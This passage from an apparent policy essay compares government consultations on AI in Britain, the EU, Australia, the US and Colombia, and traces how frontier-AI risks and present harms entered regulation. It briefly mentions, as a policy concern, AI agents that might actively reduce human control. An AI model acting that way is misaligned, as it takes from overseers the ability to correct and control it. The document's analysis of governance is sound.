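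The consultation had 33 questions, mostly about the machinery of regulation. Question 5 asked whether the principles would cover the risks posed by AI, and question 6 asked what was missing from them, so respondents could raise any risk. Three more questions concerned foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build products such as ChatGPT. They asked who should be legally responsible for what these models do, whether measuring the computing power used to train them could help govern them, and whether other approaches would work better. None of the 33 questions mentioned weapons or loss of control, but the questionnaire did not exclude these subjects, since the question on computing power was about a tool useful mainly for identifying the most capable models.

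Officials also misworded a question in an annex, asking whether making organisations disclose their use of AI would "adequately ensure transparency" when they had meant to ask whether it would "improve" transparency. Someone who thinks disclosure is helpful but insufficient would answer no to the first version and yes to the second. Officials issued the correction on 4 July, almost two weeks after the consultation had closed. At least one respondent answered the intended version, so both were in circulation.

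### What respondents found missing

That respondent was the Public Law Project (2023), a legal charity that works for fair decisions by public bodies. It mainly criticised the white paper's "almost complete failure" to consider AI in the public sector, and it described the government's plan to learn as it went along as "hurt first, fix later". The charity had already found more than 40 automated systems in areas such as immigration, benefits and policing. It pointed to systems that legal challenges had stopped abroad, including Australia's Robodebt scheme and a Dutch system for assessing people's risk of fraud. It wanted Parliament to place legal duties on public bodies and require them to report on their algorithms and tell people when a decision had involved automation. With 29 other organisations and individuals, it also called for a specialist regulator.

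The charity sensibly answered only the questions within its expertise and skipped all three on foundation models. Its silence on advanced systems is therefore not evidence of whether it thought them dangerous.

Connected by Data, a group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, objected that ministers had no plan for acting on the public's views and had given regulators too little power and money. It also warned against overlooking near-term harms through an "overfocus on remote and extreme risks". The white paper gave existential risk only part of one sentence, so this warning makes more sense as a comment on what had happened since March. The group did say that political and technological developments had already outpaced the proposals.

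### A summit announced before the consultation closed

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 March | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, publishes its letter calling for a pause in AI development |
| 29 March | The government publishes the white paper |
| 24 May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 30 May | The Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction, signed by those three executives and many researchers |
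| 7 June | The government announces a global summit on AI safety |
| 21 June | The white paper consultation closes |
| 1–2 November | The summit takes place at Bletchley Park |

The government announced the summit two weeks before the consultation closed, when officials could not yet have analysed the responses, so Sunak almost certainly did not decide to hold it because of the consultation.

Officials then gave the summit a very different scope from the white paper's. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". The scope also included some specialised models with dangerous abilities. The summit would focus on misuse, such as help with biological attacks or cyberattacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems.

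When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, in July 2023, they defined frontier models as ones that "exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced existing models and can perform a wide variety of tasks. Read literally, this excludes every model already on sale. British officials, who said they were building on definitions from companies and civil society, used "match or exceed", which includes the best existing models.

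The government did not hold a formal consultation on this scope. It arranged four preliminary events with the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and the trade body techUK, and met civil society groups. Members of the public could ask officials questions on X and LinkedIn. The summit had room for about 100 people.

### The critics and the government's defence

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Amnesty International and Mozilla, published an open letter to Sunak. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) reported that the signatories called the summit a "closed door event" preoccupied with speculation about remote risks, and complained that the companies behind the AI systems were also trying to influence the rules. They wrote that for millions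 of people the danger was being sacked by an algorithm or unfairly profiled for a loan because of their postcode. Amnesty International's *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023) likewise urged governments not to focus on "alarmist narratives".

Davies and Birtwistle (2023) of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, had made the most careful version of this argument in September. *Seizing the 'AI moment'* divided AI harms into accidents, misuse, harms from the supply chain (such as poor working conditions) and changes to the structure of society. They thought "AI safety" should cover all four, as food safety covers more than poisoning. They warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would in practice leave all existing systems out of international efforts to govern AI.

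The definition that officials used at the summit was slightly broader than that, because the best models of 2023 met it. But it excluded biased hiring tools and the benefits software that worried the Public Law Project. Davies and Birtwistle were also right that a frontier makes a poor target for regulation because it moves. A model that could help an amateur make a pathogen would be no safer a year later, when better models had overtaken it and it no longer counted as frontier AI.

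The government replied that it did not mean to minimise misinformation, discrimination or mass automation, but thought they were better dealt with by existing international bodies and each country's domestic policy, which in Britain meant the white paper. This is a reasonable account of a two-day meeting, but the white paper created no new legal duties and, according to the Public Law Project, had almost ignored one of the main users of AI. The summit produced no binding rules for frontier AI either, so the new measures in place at the end of 2023 were promises by companies and principles for public bodies to consider.

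The critics also called extreme risks speculative. That claim is harder to defend since the Hugging Face break-in, but their case for dealing with harms to workers and benefit claimants does not depend on it. Davies and Birtwistle also expected pre-release testing to help with many kinds of risk.

### Where the February 2024 response came from

In February 2024 the UK Government published its reply to the consultation, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). The government said it had included the results of the summit, so readers can compare what it took from the summit with what it took from the consultation.

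Officials had received 409 written responses. Removing duplicates, blanks and spam left 359, and staff sorted these by hand, where Canada's officials would later use language models. But 84 of the 359 were emails that did not follow the questions. Officials read them and drew on them for the written summaries, but left them out of all the figures:

84 ÷ 359 ≈ 23%

Nearly a quarter of respondents could therefore influence the description of what people thought, but not the proportions. Anyone who ignored the questions to write about something the government had not asked about was likely to be in this group. The questionnaire clearly affected the official record, but the published document does not show which concerns it affected.

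Respondents to the foundation-model questions asked for more than the white paper had offered. Many thought these models might need their own rules. Nearly a quarter stressed how hard it was to determine who was legally responsible for what the models did, and about a fifth were worried about how the models used data. Half thought computing power was a poor basis for deciding which models to regulate. Fewer than a tenth supported moratoriums, bans or limits. On a related question, a majority disagreed that existing law would allocate responsibility fairly.

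Ministers cited these "repeated calls" as a reason for exploring requirements on the developers of highly capable general-purpose models, so the consultation helped make the case for regulating frontier companies. But respondents seem to have wanted this mostly because of opaque technology, unclear liability and doubtful data. Some mentioned malicious use. Loss of control does not appear in the summary of their answers on foundation models.

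That subject entered the response through a discussion paper written for the Bletchley summit, which officials used when they discussed "autonomy risks", including the possibility that AI agents might actively reduce human control. The summit also gave them the AI Safety Institute, which would test new models, and the companies' promise to give it priority access. Seven companies had published their safety policies, and an international group of experts would report on the science. The consultation and the summit had both led ministers to the same companies, but for different reasons.

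One idea from the pause letter also appears in the ministers' list of questions for future policy, which includes when it might be necessary to pause the development of a model. Ministers cited the letter when they noted that leading figures were asking governments to respond to the pace of development. A few respondents had also suggested moratoriums, so the letter may not be the only source of the question.

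The response still proposed no law on frontier AI, and ministers said they would legislate only when confident that it was "the right thing to do". They argued, however, that every country would eventually need binding rules for the most capable systems, and suggested using both computing power and tests of what models can do to decide which systems to cover. This partly met respondents' objection to using computing power alone.

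Some present harms also got attention. Ministers gave regulators £10 million to improve their skills and asked them to publish their plans for AI. They required government departments to use the official standard for reporting on their algorithms. The Public Law Project had asked for compulsory reports under that standard, although it had wanted the obligation written into law.

### An institute without a law

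Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The new government repeated the aim in the King's Speech that month but had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. The institute still relied on voluntary access from companies.

In February 2025 ministers renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. They said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit without a public consultation. Fraud and abuse images are present harms, so security policy covers some present harms as well as future risks.

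The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the restrictions on decisions made entirely by software, except those based on sensitive personal data. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights still found the law on discrimination by AI patchy. Britain had by then built considerable expertise on advanced systems, but the Bletchley agenda had changed what officials study much more than what companies must legally do.

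### Six concerns in Brussels

The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had asked its questions three years before Britain. From 20 February to 14 June 2020 it consulted on a white paper about AI and received 1,216 contributions. Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2023), in *AI Regulation in the European Union*, describe the questionnaire. Respondents rated the importance of six concerns from 1 to 5:

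- AI may endanger safety.
- It may breach fundamental rights.
- It may lead to discriminatory outcomes.
- It may take actions that nobody can explain.
- It may make it harder for people to get compensation for harm.
- It may be inaccurate.

None of these is specific to advanced systems. "Endanger safety" comes closest, but the Commission was particularly interested in the rules on safety and liability, so most respondents probably thought of a faulty car or medical device. As with Northern Ireland's question on oversight, a high rating could have come from someone afraid of losing control of AI or from someone worried about a hospital's diagnostic software. Respondents could also add written comments, as in most consultations.

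Tallberg and colleagues used the answers to find out what interest groups wanted. They excluded 460 contributions that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens, which left 505. They averaged each organisation's six ratings to measure its level of concern, and its answers on six possible legal requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, to measure how strict a law it wanted.

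| Type of organisation | Concern about AI (1 to 5) | Preferred strictness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| Non-governmental organisations | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted lighter rules, but even they rated most of the proposed requirements as important. Technology companies seemed less concerned than other businesses, though the evidence for this was weak, and they wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and other groups was wider in countries with stronger AI industries. The averages were so close to the maximum of 5 that the questionnaire could not show much about how strongly the groups with the highest ratings felt.

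The average also depends on the list. Imagine an organisation that thinks ordinary AI is a moderate problem and advanced AI an enormous one. It might rate safety at 5 and the other five concerns at 3:

(5 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3

It would appear less worried than the average business. This does not undermine the finding about businesses, because the same list applied to everyone, but it means the study measures concern about the Commission's six subjects rather than about AI in general. Tallberg and colleagues assumed the main conflict was between innovation and protection, and two of them later used the same contrast in their seven-country survey experiment.

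The aerospace company Thales had the opposite objection to the framing, complaining that the questionnaire seemed to put more emphasis "on concerns than on opportunities". The two objections can both be right, since a list can leave out opportunities as well as more serious risks.

### How systemic risk got into the AI Act

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its draft reflected the questionnaire's framing. It banned a few uses of AI and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. A model with no fixed purpose had no obvious place in this scheme.

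General-purpose AI then entered the draft law in stages. The Future of Life Institute asked for its inclusion in comments on the draft in August 2021, well before the institute's famous letter. That November, the member states' negotiators added an article on general-purpose systems, at first largely to exempt them. France proposed obligations for these systems in 2022. That September, OpenAI told EU officials that its GPT-3 model was not in itself high-risk. The member states adopted a common position that included general-purpose systems on 6 December 2022.

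ChatGPT had come out six days earlier, too late to have put the subject on the agenda, as people often assume it did, but it made the subject much harder to drop. On 17 April 2023, members of the European Parliament working on the Act answered the pause letter with their own. They distanced themselves from its more alarmist statements but shared its concern about the speed of development, called for a summit on very powerful AI, and promised rules tailored to foundation models. In June, Parliament adopted a position that would require developers of these models to reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

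Tallberg and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to weaken the law, and an open letter of June 2023 in which about 150 business executives called for laxer rules. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued for leaving foundation models to codes of conduct. In December, the negotiators agreed on two levels of obligation. All providers of general-purpose models would have to supply certain documentation, and those whose models posed a "systemic risk" would have to do much more.

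The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". This wording is very close to the Bletchley definition and to the companies' definitions behind it. European negotiators may have borrowed it from Britain or from the same sources, but they did not get it from the 2020 questionnaire.

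A model is presumed to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ basic arithmetical operations. Engineers often estimate this number with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17 trillion tokens of training text would just exceed the threshold:

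6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁵

This calculation does not depend on how the model is used, whereas the 2021 draft regulated systems according to their use. Providers of such models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

Systemic risk under the Act includes more than catastrophe. The Act's explanatory text lists weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves and problems in keeping AI under human control, but also harmful bias, disinformation and damage to privacy. It did not settle which of these risks companies would test for.

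### The shorter list of 2025

Independent experts made much of that decision when they drafted a code of practice for the Commission, with comments from about 1,000 participants. The code is voluntary, but it is the most straightforward way for a company to show that it complies with the Act. The final version of 10 July 2025 names four systemic risks that companies must always assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
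- loss of control;
- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of people.

Earlier drafts had large-scale discrimination on the main list, but in the third draft the experts moved it to a group of further risks for companies to consider. Under the final code, companies still have to look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, which can still cover discrimination. But they have much more discretion over discrimination than over loss of control, which they have to assess in every case.

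The priorities have almost reversed since the 2020 questionnaire, when discrimination was one of the Commission's six concerns and loss of control was not. The comparison needs some care because the Act deals with most discrimination through its rules on high-risk uses, which do not depend on how capable the model is. A company that sells hiring software has duties under those rules regardless of the code's provisions on frontier models.

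The Act scheduled most of its high-risk rules for August 2026, a year after its duties on general-purpose models began. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, partly because the necessary technical standards were not ready. It did not propose a similar delay for systemic risk. On compensation, another of the six concerns, the Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it. The EU had meanwhile extended its ordinary product-liability rules to software.

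Companies and several governments had been campaigning for lighter regulation in general. The high-risk rules would have been their obvious target even if nobody had mentioned extinction, because those rules apply to many more businesses than the duties on a few frontier developers. This sequence is therefore weak evidence that concern about catastrophe distracts governments from present harms.

### How the new risks arrived

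The influence of the 2023 open letters is the easiest to trace. Members of the European Parliament replied to the pause letter within a month, and British ministers cited it in their response to the consultation. The letter mentioned propaganda and job losses as well as catastrophe, but politicians took up its concern about the pace and power of new models.

Not every letter had such an effect. The letter from 150 executives may have contributed to the lighter treatment of most general-purpose models, but by November three governments were arguing for the same position. The civil society letter appeared two days before the Bletchley summit, much too late to change the summit's scope. That failure is poor evidence that the argument about present harms was weaker, especially since the same groups had been making it all year.

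Lobbying is harder to trace, and the lobbyists wanted different things. The Future of Life Institute pressed for tougher rules on general-purpose AI, while OpenAI argued that its model should not count as high-risk. Company leaders warned the public about extinction in May, two of their firms helped to write the frontier definition in July, and their industry resisted parts of the AI Act throughout. Sunak met three of these leaders two weeks before announcing the summit. The timing suggests that the meeting influenced his decision, but the extinction statement came out between the meeting and the announcement and could also have influenced it.

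The Bletchley summit gave officials a deadline, a reason to define frontier AI, and an institute that would continue working after the summit. The experts who drafted the European code turned a broad legal phrase into four named risks. By then the EU had already decided to govern advanced systems, and the details depended on fairly small groups of specialists.

This sequence fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. ChatGPT and the letters drew attention to a problem, and proposals for testing models and regulating general-purpose AI were already available. His account also explains why Britain and the EU reacted differently to the same events. EU negotiators could add a chapter to a bill that was already halfway through the legislature. The British government had just decided against legislation in its white paper, so the prime minister called a meeting and founded an institute.

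### What a questionnaire could not prevent

A consultation's framing therefore does not fix which risks are governed. Loss of control entered European policy even though it was not among the six concerns the Commission listed. In Britain, a white paper mentioned the risk only in passing, and an international summit on the subject followed within eight months. Governments get their ideas from many places and can still consider a risk that their consultations left out.

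Framing may still have affected the timing. Three and a half years passed between the European questionnaire and the agreement on systemic risk. If the Commission had asked about very capable systems in 2020, specialists might have sent proposals in time for the first draft. They might equally have sent nothing useful, since such models barely existed and few officials took the subject seriously.

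The framing of the consultations may also have affected the structure of the rules. When they took up advanced systems, Britain kept its five principles for regulators and put frontier AI under a separate institute, while the EU kept its categories of use and added a separate chapter for models. A biased recruitment tool built on a frontier model now falls under both parts of the European law, with different duties for the company that made the model and the one that sells the tool. A government that had asked about both kinds of risk together might have designed one system for them, though it could also have concluded that two were better.

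These cases also have a selection problem, because in each one the missing risk was eventually added to policy. Famous scientists, wealthy companies and a very popular chatbot drew attention to advanced AI. If a consultation left out a risk without such advantages, that risk might stay out of policy and hardly anyone would notice. The Public Law Project's complaint is a possible example. Ministers made departments report on their algorithms, but did not create the specialist regulator or the new legal duties that the charity wanted for public bodies.

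Framing still mattered after the consultations ended, but in documents that far fewer people read, such as the scope note for a summit, the definition of a "high-impact capability" and an appendix to a code of practice. Someone who wanted frontier companies to test their models for discrimination would have done better to comment on the third draft of that code than to rate discrimination a 5 in the 2020 consultation.

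## Who answers consultations, and whether governments act on the answers

Few people would know about the third draft of a European code, let alone have the time and expertise to comment on it. If the framing of a consultation affects policy by changing people's answers, its effect depends on who answers and whether officials act on the answers.

### Nine hundred submissions from three countries

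In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) compared three consultations. Australia asked about responsible AI from June to August 2023 and received 510 submissions. The United States asked in February and March 2024 about powerful AI models that anyone can download, and received 326. Colombia asked about a draft roadmap for ethical and sustainable AI in January and February 2024, and received 73. Australia received about 19 submissions per million people, while the other two countries each received roughly one per million.

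The table shows who responded, based on Aaronson and Moreno's counts. (Some of the Australian percentages in their text are slightly different.)

| | Australia | United States | Colombia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 36% | 74% | 1% |
| Companies | 24% | 9% | 25% |
| Universities and think tanks | 15% | 8% | 58% |
| Non-profits | 15% | 5% | 4% |
| Trade associations | 7% | 3% | not separate |
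| Government bodies | 1% | 0% | 11% |
| Other | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The Australian column leaves out 63 submissions that the government did not publish. The Colombian column is hard to compare with the others because the ministry asked respondents which sector they worked in. A professor who wrote in a private capacity would probably count as a university response in Colombia and as an individual in the United States. Still, nearly four in five Colombian respondents claimed expertise in education, research or innovation, so the ministry did not hear from a cross-section of the country.

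Aaronson and Moreno object convincingly that governments did little to reach people beyond the usual insiders. The American agency relied on an official notice and speeches at Washington think tanks. Colombia's science ministry posted the call on its website and did not announce it on social media until five days before the deadline. Aaronson and Moreno are less convincing when they treat low turnout as a failure in itself because less than 1% of each population took part. Every national consultation would fail that test, since a 1% response in the United States would mean more than three million letters.

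All three governments gave people something to read before they commented. The United States supplied definitions, legal background and nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, though most respondents answered only a few. Australia held 12 meetings with 549 participants and published a discussion paper with links to further reading, but officials wrote the paper for readers who already knew something about AI governance. Colombia's ministry released its draft two days before the consultation opened but did not include it in the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find.

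The Robodebt scandal may have affected the Australian response too. A royal commission reported on Robodebt, an unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, while the consultation was open. Aaronson and Moreno suggest that the scandal made people more willing to comment. It may also have turned their attention to harms from ordinary algorithms, but the study did not sort the comments by type of risk, so its results don't show whether this happened.

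Aaronson and Moreno then judged each government on a scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide. They concluded that all three had informed, consulted and acknowledged the public, but none had been "responsive", because none had really changed its policy.

Their case is strongest for Colombia. The ministry published the final roadmap on 12 February 2024, six days after the consultation closed, with the same structure and content as the draft. Six days was enough time to read the 73 responses, but not to rethink a national roadmap. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno by email that its technical team had analysed the comments carefully and incorporated relevant ones, but it did not mark what it had changed.

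In the American case, the official in charge said in a speech on 21 March 2024 that the agency had "listened to concerns", six days before the comment deadline of 27 March.

The verdict on Australia seems too harsh. In its interim response of January 2024, the government set out what people had told it and what it would do. It cited suggestions from the software company Salesforce, the Insurance Council of Australia and an anonymous individual. The consultation also had a modest but real result: after respondents asked for specialist oversight, the government created a temporary group of experts to help design safeguards.

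### From guardrails to a plan without them

Australia's 2023 discussion paper asked which risks existing laws failed to cover, and whether the government should ban any uses of AI. In the interim response, ministers said they would consider mandatory guardrails, meaning legal duties for organisations that develop or deploy AI in high-risk settings.

In September 2024 the government consulted again, this time on ten guardrails. Organisations would have to test their systems, keep humans able to intervene, tell people when AI was involved and give them a way to challenge decisions. Officials proposed applying these duties to high-risk uses and to advanced general-purpose models, arguing that nobody could foresee all the uses and risks of such models. The proposals therefore covered both present harms and advanced systems with one set of rules, which neither Britain nor the European Union had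 done.

The guardrails did not become law. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing work on them until ministers had checked whether existing laws were inadequate. That December the government published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and a new AI Safety Institute instead.

The two consultations seem to have helped turn a general question into a detailed proposal, but not to have affected whether it survived. Even their contribution to the proposal is uncertain, because ChatGPT, the European AI Act and the Bletchley summit were all pushing governments in the same direction at the time. In late 2024 Australia would have looked like a success for consultation, but by 2026 the consultations had left no trace in its law. Asking about both kinds of risk did not preserve the proposed rules for either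 once the government's economic priorities had changed.

### Three American questions in 19 months

In the United States, federal bodies put three very different questions to the public between February 2024 and September 2025.

The first came from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. President Biden had ordered it to consult on the risks and benefits of powerful models whose weights are widely available. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output, and anyone who has them can run the model or alter it.

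NTIA's *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) asked about privacy, effects on fairness in areas such as healthcare and housing, and threats to infrastructure, public health and defence. It also asked which risks were most severe and, separately, which were most likely, a distinction that many surveys don't make clearly. Similar questions covered benefits, so respondents could raise present harms, risks from advanced systems, or enthusiasm for open models.

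Loss of control was the exception. Biden's order defined "dual-use" models as ones that perform well at tasks posing serious risks, and gave three examples: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. NTIA quoted the definition in the main text of its request but left out the examples. It did ask one question about ways to "regain control", but this meant control of weights that had already spread, not of a model that resists its operators.

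The examples appear again in the resulting report, NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (July 2024). Officials counted 332 comments, six more than Aaronson and Moreno did, and wrote that their findings were "based in large part on this feedback" and on wider discussions with experts. NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being, but monitor the risks and be ready to act. It thought the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be.

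The recommendation matched the views of anonymous commenters, who had strongly favoured open models, but this does not show that their comments caused it. As NTIA noted, the government had a long-standing policy of supporting wide access to digital technology.

The second question came within weeks of President Trump revoking Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on behalf of the White House, asked which actions would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep burdensome requirements from hampering private companies. It had no numbered questions, and respondents could write about any AI policy. Officials suggested about twenty topics, including chips, energy, privacy, intellectual property, export controls and "risks, regulation and governance".

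This time NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, posted 10,068 of them. About 755 came from organisations, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by IAPP, the association for privacy professionals. Nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded were worried about companies training AI on copyrighted work.

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025 without any guidance on copyright. Officials had listed copyright among the topics for public comment, and over 9,000 people had responded on it. In a speech announcing the plan, Trump took the opposite side from the respondents, arguing that copyright enforcement should not go so far that it held back innovation.

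Organisations got more of what they asked for on some subjects. IAPP found that the plan reflected widespread requests for AI education, more energy and data centres, and cooperation between government and companies. The plan left out a national privacy law and guardrails for high-risk uses, which were also among the organisations' most common requests. The White House added priorities that few organisations had raised, such as a campaign against "woke AI".

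The requests that succeeded fitted the purpose stated in the notice, while those missing from the plan would all have restrained AI companies. Trump had set that purpose in an executive order before anyone commented, so his aims explain the pattern at least as well as the comments do. The plan had no legal force, but three executive orders signed with it bound federal agencies on "woke AI", permits for data centres and exports of American AI.

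Advanced systems still got some attention. IAPP mentions investment in evaluating the reliability of AI systems and in understanding how they work so that people can control them better. As in Canada's strategy, work on control fitted government ambitions more easily than limits on companies did.

In the plan, the White House also ordered the third consultation. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked the public to identify federal rules that "unnecessarily hinder" the development or use of AI. All six questions were about barriers. Respondents could say which rules hindered AI, what AI could do without those rules, and which waivers or exemptions agencies should use more.

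Officials acknowledged that "complete de-regulation" would not deliver AI's benefits, and they asked how to change unsuitable rules while preserving their aims. But they listed requirements for human oversight among the old assumptions that might not suit AI. They were inviting people to report human oversight as a possible obstacle, whereas Northern Ireland's questionnaire presented it as a principle for people to support.

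The consultation included no question for people who thought the law did too little about AI. They could have defended an existing rule, but they would have had to guess which rules others would attack.

Trade groups found the request much easier to use. Axios' *White House fields feedback on AI red tape* (2025) described the request as a chance for industry to tell the government what not to regulate. Many groups asked for faster permits and a federal override of state AI laws, even though the request was about federal rules. NetChoice, which represents technology companies, wanted to scrap the voluntary safety commitments that many firms had signed under Biden, and called the task of working out what counts as bias "impossibly vague". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, began its *Response to OSTP's Request for Information on Regulatory Reform for Artificial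 Intelligence* (2025) by praising the AI Action Plan, which came out of the previous consultation.

The Office of Science and Technology Policy had warned that it would not respond to individual submissions. Respondents therefore had no promise that the government would tell them whether it had taken their advice, or explain why if it had not.

Across the three requests, the question changed after policy did, so they are poor evidence that framing drives policy. But they show how one consultation can set the scope of the next, because the first Trump request led to a plan that required officials to ask only about barriers.

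### Who brings evidence

The content of comments may matter more than their number. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examines the evidence that people cite when they write to American agencies about AI. It looks for signs of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that are supposed to govern them. One form is "information capture", in which companies submit so much technical material that nobody else can compete.

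They identified 40 dockets (the official files for proposed rules or requests for information) that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. These held 13,698 comments, of which Tran and colleagues analysed 2,664. A language model extracted the citations, and the researchers checked its accuracy against a sample they had marked by hand. They then estimated how many sources each type of commenter cites, allowing for length. Their result amounts to:

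expected citations = 4.0 × m × (length ÷ typical length)^1.26

The multiplier m is 1 for businesses.

| Type of commenter | m | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 2.5 |

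Businesses cite about half as many sources per word as universities. The differences among the top four groups could be due to chance, but the gap between them and businesses is clear.

The type of evidence also varied. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, government bodies more than five times as many, and civil society organisations more than three times as many. The differences in legal citations were less consistent than the abstract suggests. Civil society organisations cited about twice as many legal sources as businesses, and trade associations more than three times as many. Government bodies and universities also cited more legal sources than businesses, but those differences were not statistically significant.

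Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little sign of information capture through public comments alone. This challenges the idea that companies overwhelm agencies with research, but it doesn't show that industry lacks influence. Trade associations mostly speak for companies, and Tran and colleagues suggest that firms write informally while their associations make the legal case. A company that built a model can also describe it from its own knowledge, without citing anything, and no university can check the description. Tran and colleagues also point out that industry has big advantages in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress.

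The September 2025 request suggests that industry may also benefit from the way a question is framed, even if its arguments don't persuade officials. A company knows exactly which rules cost it money, but the people those rules protect are scattered, and many don't know that the rules exist or that officials are reconsidering them. Businesses also wanted lighter rules than other groups did in the EU's 2020 consultation, but that questionnaire at least asked everyone which requirements they considered important.

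The title refers to a distinction between "honest brokers", who widen policymakers' choices, and "issue advocates", who argue for one of them. Tran and colleagues class civil society organisations as honest brokers because these organisations cite many kinds of source. But a campaign group could also cite many kinds of source in support of a single demand, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not record which policies a comment supported.

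They also found that most organisations that cite evidence cite some of their own, but that 38 commenters accounted for 55% of these self-citations. The 38 included civil society groups, companies, universities and trade associations. If anyone dominates the supply of evidence, it may be a few very active organisations from several sectors.

### The comments that drop out

Tran and colleagues narrowed 13,698 comments to 2,664. They removed 10,452 that were under two pages long, along with duplicates, attachments and files that software could not read. At least 8,327 of the short comments came from individuals, and most of the others were about a paragraph long.

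Fewer than 709 comments from individuals can have remained, because businesses, with 709, were the largest group left. So the share of individuals' comments that survived was less than:

709 ÷ (709 + 8,327) ≈ 8%

This is a sensible way to study citations, since a 113-word letter is unlikely to contain any. But the individuals in the results are the unusual ones who wrote at length, so the study is almost no guide to the public. It probably also understates how much more evidence organisations cite than individuals do.

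An agency can still learn something from a short comment. Tran and colleagues reproduce two nearly identical letters, one from an animation artist and one from a small business owner. Both wrote that AI companies had used their work without consent and were now selling it back to their clients. The shared wording shows that somebody organised a campaign, but an artist who signs a template may still have lost work. A researcher who removes such letters because they lack citations or duplicate one another also removes the main thing that individuals wanted to say about AI in 2025.

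Other analysts made similar choices. IAPP concentrated on the 755 organisations when it compared the comments with the AI Action Plan. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, studied submissions to the same request from bodies ranging from large technology companies to universities. This focus is reasonable for understanding what organised interests want, but a reader who knew only this research could easily conclude that the argument over American AI policy was about guardrails and data centres, when most of the people who wrote in were worried about copyright.

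None of these studies measures how often commenters raised loss of control. A researcher could search the 10,068 published responses for mentions of it and compare the short letters with the long ones. The same search is possible with Canada's dataset.

### Whether comments change rules

Political scientists have studied American rulemaking for decades and disagree about how much comments matter. Comments on a proposed rule carry more legal weight than replies to a request for information, because the agency must consider those comments before it issues the final rule.

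In a 2026 study that Tran and colleagues summarise, Alexander Love analysed 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. When agencies cited a comment, they made no accompanying change to the binding text about two-thirds of the time. They often cited comments only to reject them, especially those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide.

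Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that agencies respond to the number and content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Studies from around 2000 had found little evidence of a bias toward business.

In *When Will They Listen?*, Shapiro looked at rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, and requests to change policy significantly less often. Agencies replied in most detail to comments about a rule's legal basis but rarely changed their policy because of them. If the same is true of AI, the trade associations that cite so much law may be getting detailed replies but few policy changes.

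Love's and Yackee's findings can both be true. Suppose an agency cites 60 comments from businesses and 20 from charities. It makes changes alongside 20 of the business comments and five of the charity ones:

citations without a change = (40 + 15) ÷ 80 ≈ 69%

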